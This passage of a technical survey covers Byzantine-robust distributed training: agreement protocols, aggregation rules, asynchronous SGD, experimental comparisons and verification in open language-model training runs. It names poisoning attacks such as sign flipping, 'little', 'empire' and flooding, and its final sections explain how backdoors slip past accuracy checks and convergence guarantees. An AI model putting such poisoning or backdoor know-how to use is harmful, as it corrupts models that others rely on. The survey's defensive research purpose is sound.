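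Identical distributions can make the deadline unnecessary. Suppose each user averages over a batch so large that, with high probability, every honest vector lies within a distance $r$ of the true gradient. The server waits until $f + 1$ of the received vectors lie within $2r$ of one another, and averages them. At least one of them comes from an honest user, so they all lie within $3r$ of the true gradient, and larger batches make $r$ as small as desired. If $f < n/2$, there are at least $f + 1$ honest users, so such a group will appear once all honest messages have arrived.

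This works with 12 Byzantine users out of 25, but the server needs the value of $r$. Byzantine users can also stay silent and make the server wait for the slowest honest user in every round. The condition $n > 3f$ thus applies to a server that continues after a fixed number of messages, whether or not those messages agree.

### Agreement without a server

The server is also a single point of failure, and one remedy is to replicate it. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), users check the models they receive from several servers, and one of these checks requires that fewer than a third of the servers be Byzantine.

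The other remedy is to have no server, so each user keeps its own copy of the parameters and exchanges vectors with the others. A Byzantine user can send different vectors to different recipients, so honest users may get different results from the same aggregation rule. As their parameters drift apart, one user's gradient becomes less relevant to the others.

A classical theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson shows that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that users agree on exactly the same vector in each round if the network is asynchronous and even one participant may fail. Older work on *approximate agreement* requires only that the honest outputs lie close together and within the convex hull of the honest inputs. Even this requires too many users for large models. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) gives $f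 < n/(d+1)$ as the condition for the standard algorithm in two or more dimensions, so a model with a million parameters would need more than a million users to tolerate one Byzantine user.

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues drop the convex hull and bound distances instead. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the diameter of the honest users' vectors and $\bar x$ their average. A protocol achieves *$C$-averaging agreement* if, for every input $x$ and every whole number $N$, the honest outputs $y$ satisfy

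$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(y)^2 \le \frac{\Delta(x)^2}{4^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\bar y - \bar x\|^2 \le C^2\,\Delta(x)^2.$$

The users can choose $N$ to bring their vectors as close together as they like. Byzantine users can move the honest average by at most about $C$ diameters, so $C$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in a server's aggregation rule.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement is equivalent to learning without a server when honest users have different data. Any averaging-agreement protocol yields a learning algorithm whose final gradient norm is at most about $CK$, where $K$ is the largest difference between honest users' true gradients at the same parameters. In the other direction, suppose each honest user $j$ holds a vector $x_j$ and uses the loss $\frac12\|\theta - x_j\|^2$. The gradient of the honest users' average loss is then $\theta - \bar x$,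 and $K$ equals $\Delta(x)$. A learning algorithm that brings the norm of this gradient down to about $CK$ therefore finds a point within about $C\,\Delta(x)$ of the honest average.

Because of the equivalence, limits on agreement imply limits on learning. In a synchronous network, $C$ can't be lower than $f/(n-f)$, and the same limit applies to $\lambda$. In an asynchronous network where users continue after $n-f$ messages, the limit is twice as high. For example, suppose there are 25 users with $f = 5$, and 10 honest users hold 0 while the other 10 hold 1. The attacker delays the messages of five users who hold 1, and the Byzantine users all send 0. Many honest users then receive fifteen zeros and five ones. They can't rule out that the five ones are the Byzantine vectors, in which case the only correct answer is 0. They must therefore output 0, and the other honest users must output values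 close to 0, although the honest average is 0.5.

### HOM-LEARN

When honest users share a distribution, $K$ is zero, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for this case, *HOM-LEARN*. All users start from the same $\theta_1$ and use a learning rate $\eta \le 1/(2L)$. In round $t$:

1. Each honest user computes the average gradient over a batch of $b_t$ fresh data points at its own parameters.
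2. It takes a gradient step with this gradient.
3. The users run averaging agreement with $N = 1$ on the resulting parameters, and each continues from its own output.

At the end, all users return their parameters from the same round, chosen using a random seed they fixed in advance. The general algorithm for different distributions also runs averaging agreement on the gradients, with an $N$ that grows like $\log_2 t$, so it needs many more messages. In HOM-LEARN, honest users never use anyone else's gradient, and Byzantine users can interfere only in step 3. Their influence there depends on how far apart the honest users' parameters are.

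The gradient steps can push honest users' parameters apart in two ways. Their gradients contain different noise, and gradients at different parameters differ by up to $L$ times the distance between them. The agreement step then halves the diameter. For $\eta = 1/(2L)$, the proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta_{t+1})^2 \le \tfrac34\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta_t)^2 + 4(n-f)\,\eta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{b_t}.$$

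With a constant batch size $b$, the squared diameter therefore settles at or below $16(n-f)\eta^2\sigma^2/b$. The error that Byzantine users can add to the average step is also bounded by a multiple of $\sigma^2/b$. Larger batches replace local momentum here.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that for any $\delta > 0$, after enough rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta_*)^2 \le \delta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\nabla Q(\bar\theta_*)\|^2 \le \delta^2,$$

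where $\theta_*$ stands for the honest users' returned parameters and $\bar\theta_*$ for their average. This is the central guarantee without a trusted server, for every number of Byzantine users that the agreement protocol can tolerate.

The batch size must eventually reach order $1/\delta^2$, but it can start small because sampling noise does little harm while the true gradient is large. One possible schedule sets $b_t = t$ until the batch reaches the required size, then keeps it constant. The paper doesn't give a total number of data points, but its proof uses on the order of $1/\delta^4$ rounds. At $1/\delta^2$ points per round, each user needs about $1/\delta^6$ points, so halving $\delta$ takes 64 times as much data.

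This count is higher than necessary because the proof treats all the early rounds as if they had a batch size of one. With $b_t = t$, the noise variance in round $t$ is $\sigma^2/t$, and its average over $T$ rounds falls like $(\log T)/T$. Substituting this average into the same inequalities gives about $1/\delta^2$ rounds and $1/\delta^4$ data points per user, up to logarithms. Halving the target $\delta$ then takes about 16 times as much data, as it does with local momentum when users process each point once.

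The constants are large, though. For 25 users, $f = 5$, $\eta = 1/(2L)$ and the trimmed-mean protocol below, the proof's bounds on the squared gradient norm add up to about $87{,}000\,\sigma^2/b$ in the long run. Guaranteeing a gradient norm of $0.1\sigma$ would require batches of about 8.7 million points.

With unlimited data, honest users could compute nearly exact gradients. If they also all started at $\theta_1$, they could train separately and still end up close together, however many Byzantine users there were. But without step 3, a small difference between two users can grow by a factor of $1 + \eta L$ per round. At 1.5 per round, it would grow by a factor of about $4 \cdot 10^{17}$ after 100 rounds, and the gradients would have to be accurate enough to offset this growth. The paper's lower bounds for learning don't rule out training separately, since they apply only when honest users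 have different data.

### Two protocols for averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' first protocol repeats minimum-diameter averaging (MDA). In each exchange, every user collects $n - f$ vectors, finds the $n - 2f$ that are closest together and averages them. Each exchange multiplies the diameter by at most $4f/(n-2f)$, which is below 1 only if $n > 6f$.

With six users, one of them Byzantine, the protocol can fail. Suppose the honest users hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker delays one of the 1s sent to the users who hold −1, and sends them −1.9 instead, so they see −1.9, −1, −1, 0 and 1. They average the four values that are closest together, −1.9, −1, −1 and 0, and get −0.975. The attacker does the same to the users who hold 1, delaying one of the −1s and sending 1.9, so the two pairs move only from ±1 to ±0.975. If the attacker sent values closer to ±2, they would move even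 less.

The second protocol uses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Users first exchange their vectors by *reliable broadcast*, in which they relay messages to one another so that each Byzantine user can get only one vector accepted. Another procedure ensures that any two honest users have at least $n - f$ vectors in common. Each user then takes the trimmed mean of the vectors it collected. In each coordinate, the difference between honest users falls to at most $f/(n-2f)$ of its previous size, so $n > 3f$ is enough to make it shrink.

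No protocol can do better in this asynchronous model. With 24 users and $f = 8$, the attacker can split the 16 honest users into two groups of eight and block all messages between them. Each honest user then hears only from its own group and from the eight Byzantine users, who all send the same vector $z$. It cannot rule out that the honest users all hold $z$ and the other eight are lying, so it has to output $z$, whichever vector the attacker chooses.

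The trimmed mean tolerates more Byzantine users than MDA and can still guarantee a more accurate average. With 25 users and $f = 1$, the proven $C$ is 0.15 for MDA and 0.82 for the trimmed mean, and no protocol can get below 0.083. At $f = 4$, the most that MDA can tolerate, the proven $C$ is 10.5 for MDA and 3.5 for the trimmed mean. MDA needs one exchange to halve the diameter when $f = 1$, but up to 12 when $f = 4$.

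MDA takes too long with many users, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues also describe a faster variant. It drops the $f$ vectors farthest from the user's own vector, which the user knows is honest, but it requires $n \ge 7f+1$.

| Method | Users needed, asynchronous | Users needed, synchronous | Largest $f$ for 25 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, fixed number of messages | $3f+1$ | $2f+1$ | 8 or 12 |
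| Repeated MDA | $6f+1$ | $4f+1$ | 4 or 6 |
| Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean | $3f+1$ | $2f+1$ | 8 or 12 |

### The last figure needs a broadcast channel

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state without proof that the synchronous trimmed mean requires $2f+1$ users. That number can't be enough if users only send one another ordinary messages.

Suppose that $f = 9$ of 25 users are Byzantine, and that eight honest users hold 0 and eight hold 1. The Byzantine users send 0 to everyone who holds 0, and 1 to everyone who holds 1. A user who holds 0 receives 17 zeros and 8 ones. After dropping the nine lowest and nine highest values, the user has only zeros left. In the same way, a user who holds 1 is left with only ones. The two groups never get any closer, even though every message arrives on time.

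If all users were certain to receive the same 25 vectors, they would compute the same trimmed mean and agree after one exchange, for any $f$ up to 12. The $2f+1$ figure thus depends on a broadcast channel, which prevents a user from sending different vectors to different recipients.

Users can't build such a channel from ordinary messages unless $n > 3f$, even with synchronous rounds. This is a classical result on the Byzantine generals problem. Suppose Carol tells Alice 0 and tells Bob 1. If Bob then tells Alice that he received a 1, she doesn't know whether Bob or Carol is lying. If Carol had to sign her messages, Bob could forward the signed 1 as proof. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* assumes that users can verify who sent them a message, but this doesn't let them prove to others what the message contained.

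With signatures or a broadcast channel, each user can do the server's work. All honest users receive the same $n$ momentum vectors, apply the same deterministic rule and keep identical parameters, so the guarantee for local momentum and any $f < n/2$ still holds. This requires extra communication. Cambus and colleagues note that synchronous Byzantine agreement takes $f+1$ rounds of messages, which is 13 rounds for each training step if $f = 12$.

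They also show that an aggregation rule that is robust at a server doesn't guarantee agreement among users. If users select the tightest group of vectors, as in MDA, but take its geometric median instead of its average, the protocol may not converge.

In two earlier algorithms for identical distributions, *ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) and *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019), users communicate only with their neighbours in a network, in synchronous rounds. In BRIDGE, each user takes a trimmed mean of its neighbours' parameters and its own, then subtracts its own gradient. ByRDiE updates one coordinate at a time. The proofs cover only convex losses and show that all honest users approach the minimiser of the population loss as their local datasets grow.

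Both require a network with enough redundant connections. After one deletes the Byzantine users and any set of up to $f$ incoming connections of each honest user, information from each of at least $f+1$ remaining users must still be able to reach everyone else. If all users are connected to one another, this condition is equivalent to $n > 3f$. Checking the condition efficiently for a general network is an open problem.

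### What agreement costs in practice

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how much their algorithms slow training down compared with a baseline that also has no server, where users average everything they receive. Each machine had two 14-core processors, two Nvidia P100 graphics cards and two 10-gigabit network connections. They trained five models on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 images. The models ranged from a few thousand parameters to about 23 million for ResNet-50.

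With ten users, the MDA algorithm for identical distributions was at most 1.7 times slower than the baseline on the ResNet models. The version for different distributions was almost three times slower. The trimmed-mean protocol was a little more than ten times slower, because reliable broadcast requires many more messages. Slowdowns were larger on the small models, where plain averaging left most of the network capacity unused.

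In a separate run, seven users trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy improved about as quickly per pass over the data as with the baseline. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe no attack in any of these runs, so the results show how the protection affects normal training, but not whether it stops an attack. They set $f = 1$ throughout. Seven users are the minimum for MDA with one Byzantine user, but tolerating several would take more exchanges unless the number of users also grew. The batch size stayed at 100, while the convergence theorem requires it to grow as the target gradient shrinks.

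### Applying each gradient as it arrives

A server that waits for every user is as slow as the slowest one. In asynchronous SGD, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and returns the new parameters only to the user who sent that gradient. This keeps fast machines busy but undermines the defences against Byzantine users in several ways.

In asynchronous training, the server may have updated the parameters many times by the time a gradient arrives. Honest users compute gradients at different parameters, so their gradients differ even without noise. The true gradient therefore no longer cancels when two honest users are compared, as it does in the convergence proof for local momentum. The server also receives only one vector at a time, so it can't take a median.

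How often Byzantine users send updates matters more than how many of them there are. If 24 honest users each send one gradient per minute and one Byzantine user sends 100, the Byzantine user sends 81% of all updates. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a flooding attack.

*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) proposed *Kardam*, the first asynchronous SGD algorithm designed to tolerate Byzantine users. Kardam gives outdated gradients less weight, filters out gradients that have changed too much relative to the change in the parameters, and limits how often a user can contribute. Damaskinos and colleagues claim resilience when up to a third of the users are Byzantine, and measured a slowdown of less than $f/n$ on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters.

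Kardam did worse in later tests. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) tested it on image classification with three and six Byzantine users. When these users sent negated gradients, Kardam failed to converge at every setting tried. With three attackers, its filters removed roughly the same proportion of honest gradients as of Byzantine ones. The paper's own method stores incoming gradients in several buffers, so the server again has a group of vectors to compare, and applies a robust rule to the buffers. It did much better under the same attacks, but those attackers didn't know the honest gradients.

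*Zeno++* (2019) gives another asynchronous algorithm with a convergence proof. According to *dSTAR* (2024), the error bound of *Zeno++* can become large if the server often uses outdated gradients.

Some proofs assume that Byzantine users do not flood the server with updates. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) covers smooth convex losses and requires that fewer than half of all updates come from Byzantine users. It is right to limit updates rather than users, since a user who sends more updates has more influence on a server that applies gradients one by one. But the server then needs a way to keep a fast attacker below that share.

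Otsuka and colleagues provide one for non-convex losses and identical distributions. In their algorithm, *Throttle*, the first gradient from each user in a round has weight $1/n$, and later ones from the same user have weights $1/q, 1/q^2, 1/q^3$ and so on, for some $q > 1$. However many gradients a user sends, their total weight is at most

$$\frac1n + \frac{1}{q-1}.$$

Once every user has sent at least one gradient, the server starts a new round and sends everyone the same parameters, so the first gradients of a round are all computed at the same point. The server clips each of these gradients around an estimate from the previous round. This is a version of centered clipping that the server can apply to one vector at a time.

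If no stochastic gradient is longer than $G$, the bound on the squared gradient has an error floor of order at most

$$c\,\frac fn\,\sigma^2 + \frac{G^2f^2}{(q-1)^2},$$

where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. The first term is the floor of synchronous training without momentum, and the second is the damage from repeated gradients. With five Byzantine users, $q$ must be at least 51 to bring the second term down to $0.01G^2$. All the repeated gradients of a fast user then count for at most 1/50 in a round of 25 users, half as much as its first gradient, so little of the advantage of asynchrony remains. The first term remains for any $q$, since the algorithm uses neither momentum nor variance reduction.

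Throttle also needs a deadline if Byzantine users may stay silent. A round ends only when all $n$ users have answered, so one silent user can keep it open forever. Meanwhile, the weights of the other users' gradients shrink towards zero. With 25 users and $q = 51$, all the repeated gradients of that round add up to at most half a normal step, after which training practically stops. Otsuka and colleagues measure progress in effective steps, the sum of these weights, which stops growing in this case.

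### Choosing a few users in each round

A server can also save time by asking only some users in each round. But Byzantine users may by chance form a majority of those asked, and a median gives no protection in such a round. If the server picks 5 of 25 users at random and 5 of the 25 are Byzantine, Byzantine users have a majority in about 3.8% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, this happens at least once with a probability of 98%. With 11 Byzantine users, it happens in 38% of rounds.

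*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) solves this with clipping. It extends Byz-VR-MARINA, in which users usually send only the change in their gradient since the previous round. The server clips these changes to a maximum length. As *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains, this limits the damage in one round even if every selected user is Byzantine. Clipping changes honest users' updates little because, for smooth losses, their gradients change by at most an amount proportional to the length of the last step.

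Selecting fewer users doesn't make the network asynchronous, though. The server still relies on a deadline to deal with silent users, because it has to decide how long to wait for those it selected and occasionally needs gradients from a larger group.

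## What the experiments show

The convergence theorems cover every possible attack, but their constants are too loose to predict how a training run will go. Experiments measure actual runs, though only under the attacks the experimenters chose. Most train small image classifiers and report test accuracy, which can show that a defence keeps a model useful but not that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small.

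### Attacks made for robust rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested local momentum against four attacks that many other studies also use:

- *Sign flipping:* each Byzantine user computes its gradient honestly and sends the negative.
- *Label flipping:* each Byzantine user computes its gradient on false labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the label $l$ becomes $9 - l$.
- *Little*, from *A Little Is Enough*: all Byzantine users send an estimate of the true gradient, shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate.
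- *Empire*, from *Fall of Empires*: all Byzantine users send $-0.1$ times an estimate of the true gradient.

A plain average would still work under most of these attacks. If 5 of 25 users run *empire*, the average is still 0.78 times the true gradient, and with sign flipping it is 0.6 times, so training slows down but keeps its direction. *Little* shifts the average by 0.2 standard deviations per coordinate. In the running example with normal noise, it shifts the median by about 0.31 standard deviations, so the median, though a robust rule, does worse here than the average.

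An attacker who faced a plain average would simply send an enormous vector. *Little* and *empire* are aimed at robust rules instead.

Krum* shows how *empire* works. Suppose 5 of 25 users send $-0.1\,\nabla Q$, and the honest gradients have noise $\sigma$ spread over many coordinates, so that two honest vectors are nearly always about $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ apart. Each score counts 19 neighbours. For an honest user with 19 honest neighbours, the score is about $38\sigma^2$. A Byzantine user has four neighbours at distance zero and 15 honest ones, which gives

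$$15\,\big(\sigma^2 + 1.21\,\|\nabla Q\|^2\big).$$

The Byzantine score is lower when $\|\nabla Q\|$ is below about $1.1\sigma$. The server then selects $-0.1\,\nabla Q$ and moves uphill at a tenth of the normal pace. Local momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ divides the noise in each message by about 14, so if the parameters move slowly, the attack works only once the gradient norm falls below about $0.08\sigma$.

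### Momentum and the aggregation rule

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran the first large test of this idea. They tested the attacks *little* and *empire* against six defences in 736 training configurations, each repeated with five random seeds, for 3,680 runs in total.

They say their method increases the variance of the users' messages but reduces the ratio of variance to squared length. Momentum lowered the variance in the earlier calculation because the messages there were scaled by $1-\beta$. If users leave out that factor and send $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t$, then with $\beta = 0.9$ the variance grows about 5.3-fold. The squared length of the true gradient's contribution grows 100-fold if the gradient stays the same, so the ratio falls by a factor of 19, as before.

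El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the highest accuracy reached during each run, so a model that peaked early and then deteriorated would still have scored well. In some configurations, an attack lowered this accuracy by at least 20% compared with training without an attack. Local momentum raised it in all of these cases and recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of them.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested more attacks and more rules. Their experiments included 1,512 configurations with five seeds each and varied the momentum coefficient from 0 to 0.999. The honest users all drew data from the same distribution. The next table lists the set-ups of this study and two others. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes in ten classes, and ResNet-20 is a standard image classifier with 20 layers.

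| Study | Data | Model | Users | Byzantine users | Images per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 25 | 5 or 11 | 32 |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Network with 4 main layers | 15 | 1 to 7 | 25 |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Network with 6 main layers | 25 | 5 or 11 | 50 |
| Ruan and colleagues | MNIST, unequal class shares | Network with 2 layers | 17 | 0 or 4 | 1 or 64 |
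| Ruan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, unequal class shares | ResNet-20 | 17 | 0 or 4 | 4 |

The experiments by Farhadkhani and colleagues separate the effect of momentum from that of the aggregation rule. With five Byzantine users and no momentum, some attacks, especially *little*, did serious damage even when the server used a robust rule. With momentum of $\beta = 0.99$, the robust rules reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack, under all four attacks and on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. These rules included the trimmed mean, both medians, Krum* and, where it was fast enough to run, MDA.

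A larger effective step can't explain the improvement, because the momentum includes the factor $1-\beta$. Without this factor, momentum also raises the effective learning rate, as Karimireddy and colleagues point out, so a comparison at the same nominal rate would mix the effect of momentum with that of a larger step.

Momentum also didn't improve comparative gradient elimination, a poor rule with no finite coefficient $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, the rule's accuracy under attack was equally bad with $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.99$. On Fashion-MNIST, momentum made no apparent difference under *empire*, *little* or sign flipping.

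The choice among robust rules mattered much less than the theory suggests. Under the bound based on $\lambda$, the coordinate-wise median needs more than six times as many rounds as the trimmed mean when 5 of 25 users are Byzantine. In the experiments with $\beta = 0.99$, both came close to the accuracy reached without an attack. This fits the view that the differences between the proven coefficients come largely from loose proofs. But an easy task can also hide real differences, because several methods may all reach the model's highest possible accuracy.

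These runs reuse data, although the theorem requires new data in every round. On CIFAR-10, 25 users with batches of 50 process about 3.1 million images in 2,500 rounds. The training set has only 50,000 images, so each is used about 60 times.

### When almost half the users are Byzantine

The central guarantee covers any honest majority, so the hardest test is the one with the smallest majority. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with 7 Byzantine users out of 15, replacing Krum* with its averaged form. The robust rules again did better with momentum, but $\beta = 0.99$ was no longer enough for good performance, which now required $\beta = 0.999$ and more rounds.

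The median shows why a larger $\beta$ is necessary. With normal noise and 5 liars among 15 users, the median can fall to the third lowest of ten honest reports, which is about $0.66\sigma$ too low. With 7 liars, it can fall to the lowest of eight, about $1.42\sigma$ too low. To reduce the bias to what it was with 5 liars, the users have to cut the variance of their reports by a further factor of 4.7.

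A larger $\beta$ also explains the extra rounds. All momentums start at zero. After 800 rounds, the length of the ordinary MNIST runs, the weights with $\beta = 0.999$ add up to only 55% of their final total. So for the first several hundred rounds, the server takes much shorter steps than it would without momentum.

### Two verdicts on centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues tested centered clipping against the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and an approximation of the geometric median. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 until pass 75 and 0.01 after that. The attacks included *little*, label flipping, bit flipping and inner-product manipulation, the family to which *empire* belongs. They raised the number of Byzantine users from 5 to 11 for inner-product manipulation to make that attack stronger.

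Momentum generally improved every rule, most of all against *little* and inner-product manipulation. Centered clipping had the best accuracy in almost all tests, and under these two attacks it nearly matched training without attackers. This is far better than its theorem guarantees, since all of these tests had more Byzantine users than the theorem's limit of 2 out of 25.

Farhadkhani and colleagues found centered clipping much less reliable. Without momentum, it did badly under the *little* attack. Raising the momentum coefficient $\beta$ to 0.99 largely fixed this, but accuracy under label flipping then dropped sharply. With $\beta = 0.9$, centered clipping did well against all four attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When 7 of the 15 users were Byzantine, momentum didn't consistently help.

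The clipping radius may explain part of the disagreement, because it has to shrink along with the noise. With a radius that suits $\beta = 0$, the server clips very little at $\beta = 0.99$, so the rule behaves almost like a plain average. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply the radius by $1-\beta$ when the users' momentum includes that factor. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider the effect of momentum on centered clipping an open question.

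Both studies used CIFAR-10 with 25 users, 5 of them Byzantine in most of the tests, and both included the *little* and label-flipping attacks. Their conclusions about the same rule still differed, so a ranking of defences from a single study is weak evidence.

### Noise does damage without any attacker

Ruan and colleagues tested whether sampling noise alone can harm training with a robust rule. They divided MNIST among 17 honest users and drew the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. The test closest to homogeneous data used $\alpha = 10$. If each user's ten shares come from this distribution, a digit typically makes up between 7% and 13% of a user's images. With $\alpha = 0.1$, most users hold mainly one or two digits.

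Each user computed its gradient on a single image per round, which makes the noise as large as possible. Without momentum, the robust rules did much worse than an average of the honest users' momentums. With $\beta = 0.9$, they did almost as well. Since no user lied, the rules themselves caused the gap.

The opposite test used batches of 64 and $\alpha = 0.1$, so there was little noise but the users' data differed greatly. Momentum made a negligible difference, and a gap to plain averaging remained with or without it. Together, the two tests support the theory that momentum reduces the part of the error that comes from noise but not the part that comes from differences between the users' distributions.

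All of their tests with attackers used strongly unequal class shares. With 4 Byzantine users out of 17, momentum improved training loss and test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but again a gap remained. These results provide little evidence about the homogeneous guarantee, because the remaining error may come from the unequal shares.

This study uses a stronger version of *little* than usual, in which the attackers know the honest gradients and the server's rule. In each round they try six shifts, between $-2$ and $2$ times a measure of the honest spread, and send the one that moves the server's output furthest from the honest average. The attack therefore adapts to the defence, but only by choosing among these six shifts.

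### Poisoning in production systems

The survey by El-Mhamdi and colleagues cites a study of much larger systems as evidence that homogeneous learning is relatively secure. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) examined production federated learning, in which a company trains a model on the devices of very many users. It concluded that these systems are highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation, such as a limit on the length of each update.

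The users in these experiments had different data distributions. In FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, each user held the characters of one writer. In CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records, each user's class shares were unequal and came from a Dirichlet distribution. The study doesn't compare identical distributions with different ones, so it can't show that identical ones are safer.

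The reassuring result from Shejwalkar and colleagues depends mainly on how few attackers there are. They argue that an attacker could realistically control at most around 0.1% of the users of a production system. Even 1% of a service with a billion devices would be ten million hijacked devices. If 0.1% of users are malicious and the server picks 50 at random in each round, about 95% of rounds include no attacker. This argument is good for large consumer services, but it doesn't apply to a few dozen organisations that train a model together, where a single dishonest member may be 5% of the total.

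### Larger models and open training runs

A language model is a more demanding test than a small image classifier. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles with 16 participants, 7 of them Byzantine. The paper also reports a similar test with an image classifier on CIFAR-10.

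One of the tested systems has no trusted server. Each participant aggregates one part of the gradient for everyone else, using centered clipping. All participants can read the whole corpus, and a public random seed determines which examples each one must process in a given round, so anyone can repeat another participant's calculation. Randomly selected validators do this in every round, and the group bans participants whose gradients don't match. In the experiments, training recovered after the attackers had been banned.

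The shared corpus makes the data homogeneous and lets participants' work be checked. If an honest validator rechecks one of 16 participants at random in each round, the extra work is about 6%, and someone who lies in every round has a 4% chance of escaping detection for 50 rounds. A robust rule is still necessary to limit the damage before the liar is banned.

Open training runs have since reached billions of parameters, and they rely heavily on verification. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside participants contributed answers sampled from the model instead of gradients. Validators confirm that a participant used the correct model with a scheme called TOPLOC, which compares compact records of the model's internal calculations.

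*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a run in which anyone could contribute updates to a 1.2-billion-parameter model. In its scoring system, Gauntlet, validators apply a participant's update and measure whether the loss goes down on both the participant's assigned data and other data. Comparing the two helps expose participants who skipped the work. The scores determine whose updates enter the model and how much each participant earns.

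The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to a validator with its own data, but someone has to trust the validators. These runs show that strangers can train a large model together with such validators checking their work. They provide much less evidence about local momentum with a robust aggregation rule, and they didn't have a fixed, known number of attackers trying to do as much damage as possible.

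### What the tests leave out

An experiment can show that a defence is weak, but success against the attacks tested proves little about the worst case. A theorem about arbitrary vectors also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The attacks of 2019 exposed weaknesses in defences that had done well in earlier tests. In their experiments, Farhadkhani and colleagues used the same shift size in *little* and the same factor in *empire* whichever rule the server used, although an attacker who knew the rule could choose better values.

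Shared software makes such comparisons easier. *ByzFL* (2025), an open-source Python library, contains standard aggregation rules and attacks and lets researchers set how much the users' data differ. If two studies of centered clipping used the same code, their results would be less likely to disagree because of an implementation detail. But a standard list of attacks also encourages researchers to design defences tailored to those attacks.

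The experimenters also knew exactly how many users were Byzantine. Ruan and colleagues, for example, trim as many values at each end as there are attackers. In practice, whoever runs the server has to guess. If the server trims three values at each end when 5 of 25 users are Byzantine, two false values can remain among the 19 it averages. If both are $1{,}000\sigma$ too low, the result is about $105\sigma$ too low. Guessing too high is less dangerous. With normal noise and no Byzantine users, trimming 11 values at each end gives a result whose variance is only about 1.5 times that of a plain average.

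When the noise is skewed, a server that trims too much can lose rare data, as the median did on the imbalanced version of MNIST. This problem doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks, because the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes of roughly equal size. Most natural collections of text or images contain many rare topics, so they may be more like the imbalanced version.

Tuning can make a defence look even better. Ruan and colleagues try several learning rates and report each method's best final result, and on CIFAR-10 they also tune $\beta$. This is a fair way to compare methods at their best, but an operator under attack has only one run, doesn't know which attack to expect, and needs clean test data to find out which setting worked.

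### Accuracy can hide a backdoor

Test accuracy is a poor check for backdoors, which affect a model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. If a backdoor changes the answers to 10 of 10,000 test images, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the test's sampling error of about 0.3 points at 90% accuracy. If the backdoor responds only to a feature that never occurs in the test set, accuracy doesn't fall.

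In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in experiments that a single participant can plant a backdoor in a model trained by plain averaging, while the model keeps its accuracy on the main task. Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors that also worked against robust aggregation rules.

None of the attacks described above for the local momentum tests is a backdoor attack. Momentum narrows the range in which false updates can go undetected, so it may well make backdoors harder to plant, but we can't confirm this from the accuracies in these studies. Checking whether an update lowers the loss doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since an update can improve the model on ordinary data and still contain one.

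The formal guarantee doesn't rule out backdoors either. Suppose one input in 10,000 has the feature that activates the backdoor, and the gradient on any single input has length at most $C$. Those inputs then contribute at most $C/10{,}000$ to the gradient of the population loss, so the length of that gradient can be no more than $C/10{,}000$ even when the model gets every one of them wrong. If the feature never occurs in the honest users' distribution, the population loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it, so even a gradient of exactly zero doesn't rule out a backdoor.

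## When honest users differ or are not the majority

If honest users have different distributions, their gradients keep disagreeing however much data they have.

Suppose a language model has to complete the sentence "The greatest tennis player of all time is", an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues' survey. For simplicity, the model has one parameter $\theta$. It answers "Serena Williams" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "Roger Federer" otherwise. Ten honest users always write Williams and ten always write Federer. The loss is the usual negative log-probability of the user's answer, so the Williams users send the gradient $p - 1$ and the Federer users send $p$. The honest average is $p - \frac12$, so training should end at $p = \frac12$. These gradients contain no noise, so a user who wrote the sentence a million times would still send the same one.

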